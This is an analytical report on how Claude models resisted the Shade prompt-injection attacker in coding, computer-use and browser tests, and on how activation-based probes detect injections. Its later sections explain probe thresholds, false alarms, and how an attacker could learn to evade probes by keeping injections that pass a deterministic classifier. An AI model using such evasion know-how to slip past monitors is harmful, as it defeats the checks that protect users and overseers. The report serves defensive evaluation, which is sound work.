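The table gives the percentage of Shade's attempts that succeeded against four Opus models with thinking on.

| Model | Anthropic's card | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 7.03 | 7.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

In February, Anthropic reported that Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in coding, but succeeded at least once in 11 of the 14 computer-use scenarios. The computer-use result is much worse than Opus 4.5's in November, but Gray Swan had since strengthened Shade, and Opus 4.5 also did badly against the new version.

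For the February results, Gray Swan used different scenarios in the coding and graphical settings and prepared Shade differently for each. VentureBeat's description of the results as "that same attack" moving from a coding environment to a graphical one is therefore misleading. Opus 4.6 may have been easier to attack when reading screens than when reading files, or Shade may have found better attacks for screens, and the two rates aren't enough to tell which.

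Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.6 in computer use but worse in coding. The decline in coding may be partly real, since expert attackers in Anthropic's live bug bounty also found Opus 4.8 less robust than Opus 4.7. But the size of the decline is uncertain. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's review of Anthropic's June card, gives Opus 4.8 an attack success rate of 2.09% in coding, less than a third of the July figure. The review doesn't mention whether thinking was on, so the difference between the June and July figures could come from the thinking setting, a change in the attacker or both.

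Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are easier to compare because the July card covers both. In both coding and computer use, Shade's success rate was more than 90% lower against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8. Some of this improvement is probably real, but in coding Shade may have practised on Opus 4.8 and not on Opus 5.

### The Mythos and Sonnet models

Anthropic's other models improved too. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, gives a computer-use attack success rate of 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview with extended thinking, compared with 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17.8% for Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview rate is about one-fortieth of the Opus 4.6 rate.

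Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards for general use. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. Digital Applied gives a coding rate of 0.41% for Mythos 5. If Anthropic's ranking covers this test, Mythos Preview's coding rate was lower.

At the end of June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was safer as an agent than Sonnet 4.6, especially in resisting prompt injection. In September's computer-use test, Shade succeeded in 2.25% of attempts against Sonnet 5 with thinking on. The figure for Sonnet 4.6 was 12.0%, but it comes from a different card, so the exact size of the improvement isn't reliable.

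By the end of July there was a fairly good case for optimism. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) concluded that prompt injection can't be prevented in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. It based this on Gray Swan's benchmark of replayed attacks, on which Opus 5 did better than every other model tested.

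### A stronger attacker in September

On September 1, Anthropic published coding results for the older Shade and for the version that Gray Swan had trained more heavily. Both versions made 200 attempts at each of the same 40 scenarios. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which Shade succeeded at least once.

| Model | Thinking | Older Shade, attempts | Older Shade, scenarios | Stronger Shade, attempts | Stronger Shade, scenarios |
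|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | On | 9.26 | 31 | 56.87 | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5 | On | 9.70 | 31 | 86.87 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 2.68 | 27 | 90.93 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 3.61 | 29 | 84.94 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 0.30 | 7 | 19.47 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.15 | 4 | 40.30 | 40 |

Even the older attacker's rates had risen since the summer. The rate for Opus 5 with thinking rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. Fable 5's rate was 9.70%, compared with the 0.41% that Digital Applied gives for the same underlying model in June. The most likely reason is that the September test allowed a safety classifier to redirect requests to Opus 4.8, which answered most of those sent to Opus 5 and nearly all of those sent to Fable 5.

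Sonnet 5 gives the cleanest comparison between the two attackers, because it answered every request itself in the test with the older attacker. With thinking on, Shade's successes rose from about 24 in 8,000 attempts to about 1,560. With thinking off, they rose from 12 to more than 3,200. The model and scenarios were the same, so the earlier rates mostly reflected the older attacker's limits.

The models' ranking also changed. With thinking on, Opus 5 was the second most robust of the four models against the older attacker but the least robust against the stronger one. Anthropic confirms that some of the new attacks worked on Opus 5 itself. Every success counted in Fable 5.1's 56.87% came through an answer from Opus 4.8, so that figure needs more careful interpretation. Only Sonnet 5 kept its rank, with the lowest attack success rate against both attackers.

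Small differences between models are hard to trust when a weak attacker rarely beats any of them. If Shade succeeds 24 times against one model and 214 times against another, the second may just have a few weaknesses that Shade happened to find. A better attacker can find weaknesses in the first model that Shade missed.

### What the earlier low rates still show

No published result shows how Opus 4.6 would do against the stronger Shade in coding, since Anthropic's September tables leave it out. Its 0% in February is close to the 0.15% that Sonnet 5 scored against the older attacker with thinking off, before rising to 40.30% against the stronger one. The February result, in which one attacker found nothing in 40 scenarios, is therefore weak evidence about what a better attacker would find.

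But the stronger attacker's rates can overstate the risk. Against Opus 5 with thinking, 90.93% of attempts succeeded on average, so an attacker would hardly need 200 of them. Shade reached that rate after practising on the test scenarios. The result shows that working attacks exist for all 40 scenarios and that a well-trained program can produce them reliably, but not that nine in ten real attacks on Opus 5 would succeed.

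Anthropic similarly calls the stronger Shade a useful stress test based on a highly permissive threat model, and plans to use it as its main coding benchmark from now on. That seems sensible. If a model already scores 0.3% against the older attacker, the next one can hardly show a clear improvement, whereas a fall from 90% to 50% would be obvious.

The scenario-level rate is less useful with the new attacker. Four of the six rows in the table are at 40 out of 40 scenarios, and the other two are at 36 and 38. An agent could become far harder to hijack on a typical attempt and still be hijacked at least once in 200 tries in every scenario.

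The lower rates against the older attacker have some value to a defender, because they suggest that an attacker of that ability would need many attempts, or some luck, to hijack Sonnet 5. Anthropic doesn't give the cost of training either version of Shade, so it's hard to judge how many real attackers could match the stronger one. The rates against the older version would offer little reassurance if training the stronger one took a few days on rented hardware, but they would stay relevant for longer if it took months of specialist work and a large archive of successful attacks.

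This result is consistent with Schneier on Security's conclusion, as long as "specific cases" means attacks that developers have already seen. Opus 5 still resisted most of the replayed attacks in September's benchmark, but the results with the stronger Shade show that this resistance doesn't extend to attacks from a better-trained opponent.

### Computer use has not had the same test

Anthropic announced the stronger version of Shade for coding only. In computer use, its September rates with thinking on were much lower:

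| Model | Attempts that succeeded (%) | Scenarios with a success (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50 | 6 |

The current gap is poor evidence that computer use is safer than coding for an agent reading hostile text. In February the order was reversed, and Opus 4.6's rate was 17.8% in computer use and zero in coding. Both times, the rate was higher in the setting where Gray Swan had most recently improved its attacker, though this could be a coincidence.

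The low computer-use rates could rise for the same reason as the coding rates, as Opus 4.5's computer-use rate did between November and February. Fable 5.1's 0.07% may be more durable because Gray Swan optimises the computer-use attacker directly on the test cases, but nobody will know until a stronger version of that attacker is tested.

In SIR, an independent computer-use test from August 2026, fixed attacks on Gemini 3.5 Flash never succeeded. An adaptive attack succeeded 8% of the time without feedback and 28% of the time with it. A developer who had run only the fixed attacks would have missed this vulnerability.

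This also matters for Shade's coding results, because the coding attacker may get little feedback from the model under test. If feedback helps as much in coding as it did in SIR, an attacker trained on Sonnet 5 itself could do better than 19.47%. The comparison is rough because SIR used a different model and different tasks.

### The thinking-setting error

Gray Swan discovered after the July card that the Claude 5 models in its "without thinking" runs had used adaptive thinking. Anthropic traces the mistake to a change in its API. On its latest models, thinking is on by default unless the developer sets the thinking parameter explicitly, and those runs had left it unset.

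In July, Anthropic reported almost the same rates for Opus 5 in computer use with thinking (0.54%) and without it (0.39%). The corrected rate without thinking is 3.57%, about 20 times the September rate with thinking.

Developers who keep the default setting, which leaves thinking on, get the safer behaviour. The July figure could have misled those who turn thinking off, perhaps to save time or money, because it gave them good reason to believe that doing so did not reduce security. Outside researchers may also have repeated the mistake, since anyone who tested these models without setting the parameter would have got thinking even if they meant to test without it.

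The two July runs without probes turn out to have tested the same model, once with extended thinking and once with adaptive thinking. Shade succeeded 15 times in one run and 11 times in the other, out of 2,800 attempts each. The difference gives a rough idea of how much these very low rates can vary when the model stays the same. In September, with the classifiers on, Shade succeeded five times against Opus 5 with thinking.

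### What thinking changes

Thinking may not help an agent resist an injection, because an attacker can supply a plausible reason for the harmful step, and a model that reasons at length may persuade itself to accept it. Thinking also gives the model a chance to notice that the instruction didn't come from the user, but Shaikh and Montaruli found with Sonnet 5 that noticing an injection isn't always enough.

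In the computer-use tests, models mostly resisted attacks better with thinking than without it. The rates for Mythos Preview and the two 4.6 models come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, and those for the Claude 5 models come from Anthropic's corrected September tests. All are percentages of attempts.

| Model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
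| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25 | 4.86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 | 3.57 |

Turning thinking off had little effect on the two 4.6 models and none on Mythos Preview. Sonnet 5's attack success rate roughly doubled without thinking, and Opus 5's rose much more. Even the Opus 5 result depends on only a few scenarios. Shade's five successes against Opus 5 with thinking all came in one scenario, while its 100 successes without thinking came in four. If the one scenario was among those four, only three scenarios had successes in one setting but not the other. Three differences in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in four. Thinking probably helps Opus 5 resist these attacks, but 14 scenarios are too few to tell by how much.

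In coding, the effect of thinking depended on both the model and the attacker. Against the stronger Shade, thinking cut the attack success rate on Sonnet 5 from 40.30% to 19.47% but raised it slightly on Opus 5, from 84.94% to 90.93%. Against the older Shade, thinking slightly lowered the rate on Opus 5 and slightly raised it on Sonnet 5, although the Sonnet 5 difference was only about 12 successes in 8,000 attempts.

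The attacker's training might explain some of this. If Gray Swan trained Shade mostly against models with thinking turned on, its attacks might contain arguments that work best on a model that thinks them through. Anthropic doesn't say which setting Gray Swan used in training. Testing an attacker trained separately for each setting would help show whether thinking itself makes a model harder to hijack.

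Many users can't turn thinking off. Anthropic's API doesn't let developers do so for Fable 5.1, and Claude Cowork doesn't allow it for any model. Developers can turn it off for Sonnet 5, but leaving it on looks safer. For Opus 5, the case for leaving it on is strong in computer use and weak in coding.

### Browser agents

Anthropic also ran its models without safeguards in its own browser test, which isn't a Shade test. In the September results, attacks succeeded in 0.28% of attempts on Sonnet 5, 2.09% on Opus 5, 2.64% on Fable 5.1 and 6.04% on Fable 5. At least one attack worked in two of the 110 environments for Sonnet 5, seven for Opus 5, ten for Fable 5.1 and 18 for Fable 5.

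Earlier models did much worse on earlier versions of the test. *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives attack success rates without safeguards of 80.41% for Opus 4.6 and 55.41% for Sonnet 4.6. For Mythos Preview, it reports that attacks succeeded in only one of 148 environments. VentureBeat counted 129 environments in the version for Opus 4.8. The figures show a large improvement, but Anthropic evidently kept changing the set of environments, so precise comparisons over time aren't possible.

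The improvement also depends on the use of old attacks, since the September test reused those developed against Opus 4.7. Browser attacks that Chen and colleagues adapted to Sonnet 5 succeeded on 30.66% of tasks, while Anthropic's attacks worked on the same model in two of 110 environments (1.8%).

Part of this gap arises because Chen and colleagues also counted attacks that only changed the agent's answer. For action goals alone, the attack success rate was 7.90%, still more than four times the rate in Anthropic's environments. The tasks and the number of attempts also differ, but the gap is in the direction we would expect if Sonnet 5 has learned to resist attacks that worked on its predecessors and still has weaknesses of its own.

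### Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The system card makes the slightly weaker claim that its performance was similar or better on every prompt injection evaluation.

How reassuring this is depends on the evaluation. In computer use, a model that matched Opus 5 with thinking would have an attack success rate of about 0.2%. In coding against the stronger Shade, attacks on such a model would succeed in about nine attempts out of ten, so a model could improve considerably on Opus 5 and still be easy to hijack.

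*Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, reports that Opus 5.5 joined Fable 5.1 in the group with the lowest attack success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark of replayed attacks. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared in Anthropic's agentic safety tests, which again suggests that resisting planted instructions and refusing harmful users are separate abilities.

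Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next models in November. Fable 5.1's results are a poor guide to how Fable 5.2 will do, because in coding they mostly reflect the answers of the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic could change those results considerably by choosing a different fallback model, without making Fable itself any more or less robust.

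### What other companies disclose

Anthropic's figures are hard to interpret, but other companies have published much less. After Anthropic's May card for Opus 4.8, VentureBeat compared what four companies disclosed about prompt injection. Anthropic reported results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsers. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors. Meta reported results on AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

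Google published a model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework for its Gemini 3 models, but VentureBeat found no prompt injection benchmark for the models. A developer choosing between a Gemini agent and a Claude agent therefore had no figure from Google to compare with Anthropic's.

The replayed-attack results in OpenAI's later card for GPT-6 Astra can be roughly compared with Claude's. But the card has no equivalent of Shade's results, which cover coding and computer use separately with safeguards off.

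For Google's models, much of the useful evidence comes from outsiders. SIR tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Gray Swan's September benchmark included Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose 9.2% attack success rate within 15 attempts was the best result for any model not made by Anthropic. VentureBeat found that Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, yet Google did better on this benchmark than rivals that had published some, so a lack of disclosure makes a model hard to assess but isn't evidence that it is weak.

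More disclosure wouldn't automatically make the companies' results comparable. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) reviewed a week in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models, and found the evidence hard to compare. Each company chooses its own tests, and two scores on the same benchmark can come from different versions of it or from agents with different tools.

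Shade results can be hard to compare even within one company. In coding, with thinking and without probes, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.56% in July, and either 2.68% or 90.93% in September. Readers can't compare these three numbers without knowing which attacker Gray Swan used and whether another model answered some of the requests. If Google or OpenAI published a Shade result of 5% without those details, readers could not tell whether its agent did better or worse than Opus 5.

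Companies also have a reason to publish less. VentureBeat headlined its comparison with the 31% rate at which attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent before safeguards engaged. Google had no injection results to quote, so it couldn't get a headline like that. Anthropic can partly offset the bad publicity by reporting much lower rates with its safeguards on, but a company with weaker safeguards or none would gain little from publishing results for its model alone.

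## How input-side probes work and how much they reduce success

Anthropic publishes two sets of Shade results for coding and computer use, one without input-side probes and one with probes inspecting tool results. Both sets use the same models, scenarios and number of attempts, so comparing them gives the best public evidence of how much such probes help. In coding, the probes most often prevented between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but at least one attack by the stronger attacker still worked in almost every scenario. In computer use, the probes usually prevented less than half of such attacks.

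### From a tool result to a flag

Researchers generally use the word probe for a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe of this kind could protect an agent as follows:

1. A tool result arrives, such as the contents of a web page, and the harness adds it to the model's input.
2. The model processes the new tokens through its layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long.
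3. The probe reads these numbers from one or more layers.
4. The probe combines them into a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the text looks more like an injected instruction.
5. If the score is above a threshold that the developer has chosen, the system raises a flag before the model makes its next tool call.

The simplest probe calculates its score as

score = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total up or down. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any total into a number between 0 and 1.

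For a toy example with three activations, let h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −1. Then w·h = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and adding b gives 0.5. The score is σ(0.5), or about 0.62, which would raise a flag at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

To train the probe, a developer collects tool results with and without injections, runs the model on them and records the activations. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the values of w and b that best separate the two groups. The model doesn't change. Running the probe adds very little computation, because the model has to compute h anyway.

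If the probe scores every token, the developer also needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose a 10,000-token file contains a 50-token injection. The injected tokens score 0.95 each and the others score 0.02. The average is about 0.025, barely higher than for a clean file. Taking the highest score instead would reveal the injection, but then any one of thousands of harmless tokens could cause a false alarm.

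### Early research and current practice

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Are you still on track!?*, used activations to detect task drift, their term for outside text leading a model away from the user's instructions. They recorded the activations after the model read the user's task, and again after it also read the outside text. Their linear probe used the difference between the two in place of h, so that it responded to what the outside text had changed. It separated drifted examples from clean ones almost perfectly, even for kinds of attack missing from its training data.

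They measured success by ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean text. ROC AUC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a developer has to pick one. A probe can have a high ROC AUC and still raise too many false alarms at any threshold that catches most attacks.

Task drift is also a difficult signal to use with coding agents, because tool results often redirect them for good reasons. If an error message reports a missing package, the agent's next step should change. A probe for coding has to distinguish harmful redirections from useful ones, which is harder than detecting an instruction in a file.

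*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes meant to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks rather than planted instructions, but some of the engineering problems are the same. Existing probes that worked on short inputs did badly on long ones. New designs helped, including MultiMax, which relies on the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. The probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes in the input, such as conversations with several turns.

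Kramár and colleagues got the best accuracy for a given amount of compute by pairing a probe with a language model prompted as a classifier. The probe takes little compute, so it can check everything, and the language model need only examine the cases the probe is uncertain about. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic runs its prompt injection probes in many of its products, and Claude Cowork always has them on. The prompt injection sections of its July and September cards say the probes are meant to spot likely injections in tool results. They don't say whether the probes read activations, what kind of classifier they use, where the threshold is or what happens after a probe flags something.

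The steps and formula above therefore describe probes in general and may not match Anthropic's. The name "probe" suggests a classifier that reads activations, but Anthropic's description would equally fit a separate language model that reads the text of each tool result. Anthropic does have experience with activation-based probes, since its *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines linear probes with separate classifiers to stop jailbreaks.

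How to interpret the results depends on what the system does after a probe flags text. If it removes the text, the attack ends. If it only adds a warning, the model can still follow the planted instruction, so the measured success rate depends partly on how well the model heeds warnings.

### The threshold and false alarms

Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless text. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for an organisation whose agents read a million tool results, 100 of which contain an injection.

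| Threshold | Injections caught | Harmless results flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 1% | 98 | 9,999 | 99% |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 70 | 100 | 59% |

At the medium threshold, the probe wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless results. About eleven in twelve flags are still false alarms, because harmless results outnumber injections 10,000 to one.

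False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If an agent reads 200 harmless tool results in a session, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87% at the low threshold, 18% at the medium one and 2% at the high one. These figures assume that errors are independent, but in practice they would probably cluster in certain projects, such as a security team's repository full of example attacks.

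A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a slower classifier re-examines everything flagged at the medium threshold, dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the correct flags. About 50 false alarms and 86 correct flags would remain. The gain would be smaller if both classifiers flagged the same harmless texts.

The best threshold depends on how much a flag disrupts the task. A warning to the model causes little disruption, so a developer can tolerate many of them. Stopping the task is much more disruptive, and users who see several pointless stops a day may turn the protection off.

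Neither Anthropic's July card nor its September card reports a false-alarm rate for the prompt injection probes. This is a serious gap, because the false-alarm rate can't be inferred from the published success rates. Every attempt in the Shade tests carries an attack, so a probe that flagged every input would score perfectly.

Anthropic's nearest figure to a false-alarm rate comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which reports that the company's jailbreak defence refused 0.05% of production traffic. If the injection probes wrongly flagged the same share of tool results, about one in ten sessions with 200 tool results would have a false alarm. By contrast, the simple scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tried rejected 7.2% of harmless tool descriptions. Neither figure is a good estimate for Anthropic's injection probes, because they do a different job from both of these systems.

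### Coding results with the older attacker

The table compares coding results without and with probes for the older version of Shade. The cut is the percentage by which probes reduced the attempt-level success rate. The last column gives how many of the 40 scenarios had at least one successful attempt, first without probes and then with them. "Adaptive" marks the July runs that Gray Swan mislabelled as having thinking off.

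| Model and card | Thinking | Without probes (%) | With probes (%) | Cut | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July | On | 7.03 | 2.09 | 70% | 23 → 15 |
| Opus 4.8, July | Off | 17.44 | 4.11 | 76% | 38 → 26 |
| Opus 5, July | On | 0.56 | 0.18 | 68% | 13 → 4 |
| Opus 5, July | Adaptive | 0.41 | 0.18 | 56% | 8 → 4 |
| Sonnet 5, July | On | 0.31 | 0.09 | 71% | 7 → 5 |
| Sonnet 5, July | Adaptive | 0.29 | 0.13 | 55% | 6 → 5 |
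| Mythos 5, July | On | 0.45 | 0.41 | 9% | 8 → 11 |
| Fable 5.1, September | On | 9.26 | 2.05 | 78% | 31 → 18 |
| Fable 5, September | On | 9.70 | 2.42 | 75% | 31 → 20 |
| Opus 5, September | On | 2.68 | 0.39 | 85% | 27 → 11 |
| Opus 5, September | Off | 3.61 | 0.42 | 88% | 29 → 12 |
| Sonnet 5, September | Off | 0.15 | 0.20 | None (rose) | 4 → 7 |

The September card also lists Sonnet 5 with thinking on, but its figures match July's and probably come from the same run.

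The results for Opus 4.8 are the most convincing because there were enough successes to measure the effect well. With thinking on, probes reduced successes from about 562 to 167 in 8,000 attempts. The two Fable rows nearly repeat the same measurement, since Opus 4.8 answered almost all of the requests in those tests. Across the four Opus 4.8 and Fable rows, probes reduced successes by 70% to 78%.

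The relative cut measures the share of otherwise successful attacks that the probes prevent, not the share of all injections they detect. Most attempts fail with or without a probe, so the probes could flag 99% of all injections and still cut successful attacks by 70% if they tend to miss the ones that fool the model.

These results also explain an apparent decline in Opus 4.8. Digital Applied's review of the June card gave coding success rates of 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Mythos 5. Both exactly match the July rates with probes, so the review was almost certainly quoting results with probes on. The gap between 2.09% and July's 7.03% is therefore not evidence that Opus 4.8 got worse or that Shade got better between the two cards. For the same reason, the Mythos 5 rate to compare with Fable 5's 9.70% in September is 0.45%, not 0.41%.

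### Coding results with the stronger attacker

In September, Anthropic ran the same comparison with the stronger version of Shade.

| Model | Thinking | Without probes (%) | With probes (%) | Cut | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | On | 56.87 | 12.80 | 77% | 38 → 36 |
| Fable 5 | On | 86.87 | 34.09 | 61% | 40 → 39 |
| Opus 5 | On | 90.93 | 18.21 | 80% | 40 → 40 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 84.94 | 17.00 | 80% | 40 → 40 |
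| Sonnet 5 | On | 19.47 | 15.76 | 19% | 36 → 35 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 40.30 | 37.51 | 7% | 40 → 40 |

For Opus 5 with thinking, the probes prevented four-fifths of successful attempts but did not make any scenario safe. If every attempt in a scenario succeeded at the average rate, an attacker would need between five and six attempts on average to succeed with probes in place, compared with about one without them.

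The benefit depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If an attacker sends a single email to a thousand agents, a drop in the success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% would mean about 180 hijacked agents instead of about 910. Needing five extra attempts would hardly hinder an attacker who can practice unnoticed on their own copy of the agent. The failed attempts could be useful to a defender who investigates flags, provided there aren't so many false alarms that the real attacks get missed.

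Probes also narrow the differences between models. Without probes, attacks succeed more than four times as often against Opus 5 with thinking as against Sonnet 5, but with probes the rates are 18.21% and 15.76%, respectively. Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate with probes, but the fallback model's role makes this weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself.

It isn't clear why probes helped Opus 5 so much and Sonnet 5 so little. The difference can't be due to chance, since even the smaller rates for Sonnet 5 with thinking represent more than 1,200 successful attacks. Sonnet 5 may already resist the attacks that probes can detect, and injections subtle enough to succeed against it may also be hard for probes to distinguish from an ordinary part of the task. If so, probes add least to the models that are already most resistant, and developers shouldn't assume that probes will cut a new model's attack success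 rate by a standard percentage.

That can't be the whole explanation. Suppose that Shade sent the same mix of attacks to both models and that the probes stopped the same ones each time. With thinking off, 17.00% of attempts on Opus 5 got past the probes and succeeded. Another 15.06% would have failed even without probes, and some or all of those may also have got past. So at most about 32% of attempts got past the probes. But on Sonnet 5, at least 37.51% must have got past, because that many succeeded with the probes on.

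Something must therefore have differed between the two tests. Shade may have varied its attacks from model to model. The probes may also have differed, as they would if they read each model's own activations. If a flag only adds a warning, the warning may affect Opus 5's behavior more than Sonnet 5's. The fallback model may also have made a difference, because it answered some of the requests sent to Opus 5 but probably few or none of those sent to Sonnet 5. We can't tell from Anthropic's published results which of these explanations is right. A count of how often the probes flagged attacks on each model would rule some of them out.

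### Computer-use results

In computer use, Shade made 2,800 attempts in each test, 200 in each of 14 scenarios.

| Model and card | Thinking | Without probes (%) | With probes (%) | Cut | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July | On | 7.14 | 5.11 | 28% | 7 → 8 |
| Opus 4.8, July | Off | 6.21 | 3.75 | 40% | 9 → 9 |
| Opus 5, July | On | 0.54 | 0.25 | 54% | 1 → 1 |
| Opus 5, July | Adaptive | 0.39 | 0.43 | None (rose) | 1 → 1 |
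| Mythos 5, July | On | 0.82 | 0.46 | 44% | 4 → 3 |
| Sonnet 5, both cards | On | 2.25 | 1.46 | 35% | 4 → 4 |
| Sonnet 5, July | Adaptive | 6.04 | 3.82 | 37% | 7 → 7 |
| Fable 5.1, September | On | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0% | 2 → 2 |
| Fable 5, September | On | 2.50 | 1.93 | 23% | 6 → 5 |
| Opus 5, September | On | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0% | 1 → 1 |
| Opus 5, September | Off | 3.57 | 3.29 | 8% | 4 → 5 |
| Sonnet 5, September | Off | 4.86 | 1.04 | 79% | 7 → 4 |

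Opus 4.8 again provides the clearest comparison with coding. With thinking on and no probes, its attack success rates were almost the same in both settings, 7.03% in coding and 7.14% in computer use. Probes reduced the coding rate by 70% but the computer-use rate by only 28%.

The earlier results for Opus 4.6 are similar. VentureBeat reported that safeguards reduced the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. With 14 scenarios, that means the number with at least one successful attack fell from 11 to 8.

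Anthropic doesn't offer an explanation, but screenshots may be harder to inspect than text. A planted instruction might occupy a small corner of an image full of menus, messages and buttons, and a classifier trained mainly on text files may not recognise it. Shade's preparation also differs between the two settings, so the attacks may be harder to detect in computer use.

In computer use, probes reduced successful attacks by as much as is common in coding only for Sonnet 5 with thinking off, from about 136 to 29. In the same September test, successful attacks on Opus 5, also with thinking off, fell only from about 100 to 92. So few scenarios were vulnerable that one or two could account for this difference. If most of the successful attacks on Opus 5 came from a scenario where the probes missed the injection, the total would hardly change, however well the probes did elsewhere.

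### Where probes made no difference

In five of the 30 rows in these tables, the probes left the success rate unchanged or cut it by less than 10%, and in two more the rate went up. Most of these rows have a fairly simple explanation.

Both increases could easily be due to chance. Opus 5's computer-use rate rose by a single success in July. Sonnet 5's coding rate with thinking off rose from 12 successes to 16 in 8,000 attempts. Even if probes had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear more than half the time.

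Gray Swan presumably ran the attacker afresh for each column, so chance affects both results. If it had replayed the same attempts and responses with probes switched on, the success rates could not have increased unless a warning somehow made the model more compliant.

This also explains how the number of broken scenarios can rise when the attempt-level success rate falls, as it did for Opus 4.8 in computer use. A scenario in which each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success will produce at least one success in about 45% of runs of 200 attempts, so it can easily be broken only in the run with probes.

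In September's computer-use test with thinking on, Shade succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5, both with and without probes. These counts are too small to show whether probes work. If probes halved the true rate for Fable 5.1, Shade would still succeed two or more times in about a quarter of tests. Results that favour probes need the same caution. The 54% cut for Opus 5 in July comes from 15 successes falling to 7, all in one scenario. If probes did nothing, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

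The coding result for Mythos 5 is harder to explain. Successful attacks only fell from about 36 to 33, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. If probes had prevented 70% of the successes, as they did for Opus 4.8, only about 11 would have remained. One unlucky scenario could produce 20 extra successes, but it couldn't also increase the number of broken scenarios by three. Something about Mythos 5, or about the attacks that work on it, may have made the probes less effective. Anthropic doesn't comment on the result.

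This matters because Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5. The September coding tests can't show whether the problem persisted, because in the runs with the older attacker, the fallback model answered almost all of the requests sent to Fable 5.

### Whether the attacker prepared for the probes

An attacker who has practised against the model and the probes together can learn to avoid being flagged, so the published reductions in attack success would be a fair test of the probes if they were measured against such an attacker. They are probably too favourable if the attacker had practised only against the model and so didn't know which attacks the probes would catch.

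Anthropic doesn't say whether the earlier Claude models on which Gray Swan trained the coding attacker had probes on, and the evidence is mixed. The results for Opus 5 suggest that they didn't, or that avoiding the probes wasn't a priority in training. Gray Swan's extra training raised the success rate without probes from 2.68% to 90.93%, but probes still reduced the success rate by 80%, compared with 85% before the training. If the attacker had learned to avoid the probes, that reduction should have shrunk much more. It did shrink more for two other models, from 75% to 61% for Fable 5 and from about 70% to 19% for Sonnet 5 with thinking.

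If Shade hadn't prepared for the probes, a similar attacker could exceed the 18.21% success rate against Opus 5 by keeping the attacks that got through and discarding the rest. A linear probe is deterministic, so the same text in the same context gets the same score each time. If the agent's task and earlier steps stayed the same, an injection that had passed once would pass again, and the success rate could climb back towards the rate without probes. Small changes in the agent's earlier steps would make this less reliable.

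The attacker could do this without the probe's confidence score, which Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks on detectors. When about one attempt in five or six succeeds, an attacker can learn a good deal just from which attempts work. At the older Shade's rate of 0.39%, only about one attempt in 256 succeeds, so learning this way would be much slower. Making a model more robust therefore also makes its probes harder to study.

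Anthropic could measure how much an attacker gains from training against the probes by having Gray Swan train one version of Shade with the probes on and another with them off, then run both on the same protected model. Anthropic would also need to publish the false-alarm rate at the threshold used in the test, because a developer could otherwise improve the result by lowering the threshold.

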